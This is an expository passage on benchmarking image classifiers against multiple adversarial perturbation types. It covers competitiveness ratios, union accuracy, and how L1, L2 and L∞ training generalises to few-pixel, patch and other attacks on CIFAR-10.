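Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy known to be achievable:

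competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the model / accuracy of the best model for that attack.

In practice, the reference is a model adversarially trained on that attack. If the reference keeps 60% accuracy and the tested model keeps 45%, the ratio is 75%. The ratio makes the choice of radii matter less, because a very strong attack also lowers the reference's accuracy. But a better training method could later raise the reference's accuracy, which would lower every model's ratio.

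The benchmark reports the average ratio over all attacks and the lowest ratio for any single attack. Dai and colleagues found decent average performance against attacks that are hard to see, but all 16 models did worse than random guessing under the worst single attack. Neither measure gives accuracy against the union of all 180 attacks, which could be lower than accuracy under the worst single attack because a union attacker can choose a different attack for each image. The average also depends on how many similar attacks the benchmark includes. Adding another attack much like L2 would give L2 robustness more weight in the average but would barely affect the worst case.

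A separate metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. It would reveal a model that resists L2 perturbations of size 0.50, the radius used in its training, but whose accuracy collapses at 0.51.

Later work reports union accuracy more directly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* studies defenders who learn about new attacks over time. Adding a regularisation term to ordinary L∞ training raised union accuracy over the paper's four attacks from 11.9% to 29.9%, mainly by improving robustness to spatial distortions. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points. Training from scratch with MAX on L∞ attacks and spatial distortions reached 39.8% union accuracy. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with the same method reached 41.0% and took about a sixth of the time, not counting the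 original training.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training on each of 21 attacks affects robustness to the others. It fine-tunes an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model on one attack type at a time for three epochs. Training on Lp attacks also improved robustness to most semantic attacks, the paper's term for changes that aren't bounded in an Lp norm, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. So the order and mixture of attacks in training can matter as much as their number.

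### Do few-pixel changes and patches belong in the union?

Whether to include sparse and patch perturbations depends on what the attacker can do. The L1 ball already covers a small part of the few-pixel threat model. Changing four pixels alters 12 colour values by at most 1 each, so the change has an L1 norm of at most 12, and a model that is robust throughout the L1 ball of radius 12 resists it. The usual CIFAR-10 tests allow changes to 20 or 24 pixels or to a 5 × 5 patch, and most of these perturbations lie outside all three balls.

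Croce and Hein tested whether training on the three norm balls also helps against other perturbations. They attacked larger CIFAR-10 networks with L0 perturbations, patches, frames and five other kinds of change, including artificial fog and elastic distortion. None of the networks in the table had trained on any of these eight attacks.

| Training | L0 | Patches | Frames | Union of all eight attacks |
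|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 7.3% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| L2 only | 13.2% | 25.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% |
| L1 only | 40.9% | 41.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| AVG | 39.7% | 36.8% | 30.8% | 10.9% |
| MAX | 35.1% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 15.3% |
| MSD | 36.9% | 35.0% | 31.8% | 12.9% |
| E-AT | 39.5% | 37.7% | 30.5% | 15.9% |

Training on L1 alone gives the best results for L0 changes and patches, but the models trained on several norms do better on frames and on the union of all eight attacks, so broader training generalises to some extent. Union accuracy falls quickly as the list of attacks grows, as the low scores in the last column show, so comparing union scores over different lists is meaningless.

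Adding few-pixel attacks also makes the estimate less certain. AutoAttack's L∞ scores barely changed under much larger ensembles, whereas few-pixel scores have fallen by many points under new attacks. The union is less affected, because a missed few-pixel perturbation doesn't matter on an image that another attack has already broken. But on images that survive all the norm-bounded attacks, the result depends entirely on the few-pixel attacks, which are the least reliable part of the test.

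Extending the training methods may also be harder than extending the test. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* found that short fine-tuning on pixel attacks made the L∞-trained model less robust to those attacks. The paper suggests the model's starting weights were too far from a stable region for this kind of training. By contrast, three epochs of E-AT had been enough to add L1 robustness.

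A report is therefore more informative if it gives the usual three-ball union first, then a second union that adds few-pixel changes and patches, with the separate scores and budgets alongside both. The separate scores are needed because union accuracy can hide robustness to one kind of attack. The few-pixel model sTRADES was the most robust in Zhong and Liu's 20-pixel tests, but its L∞ score of zero makes its union accuracy zero, the same as an undefended network's.
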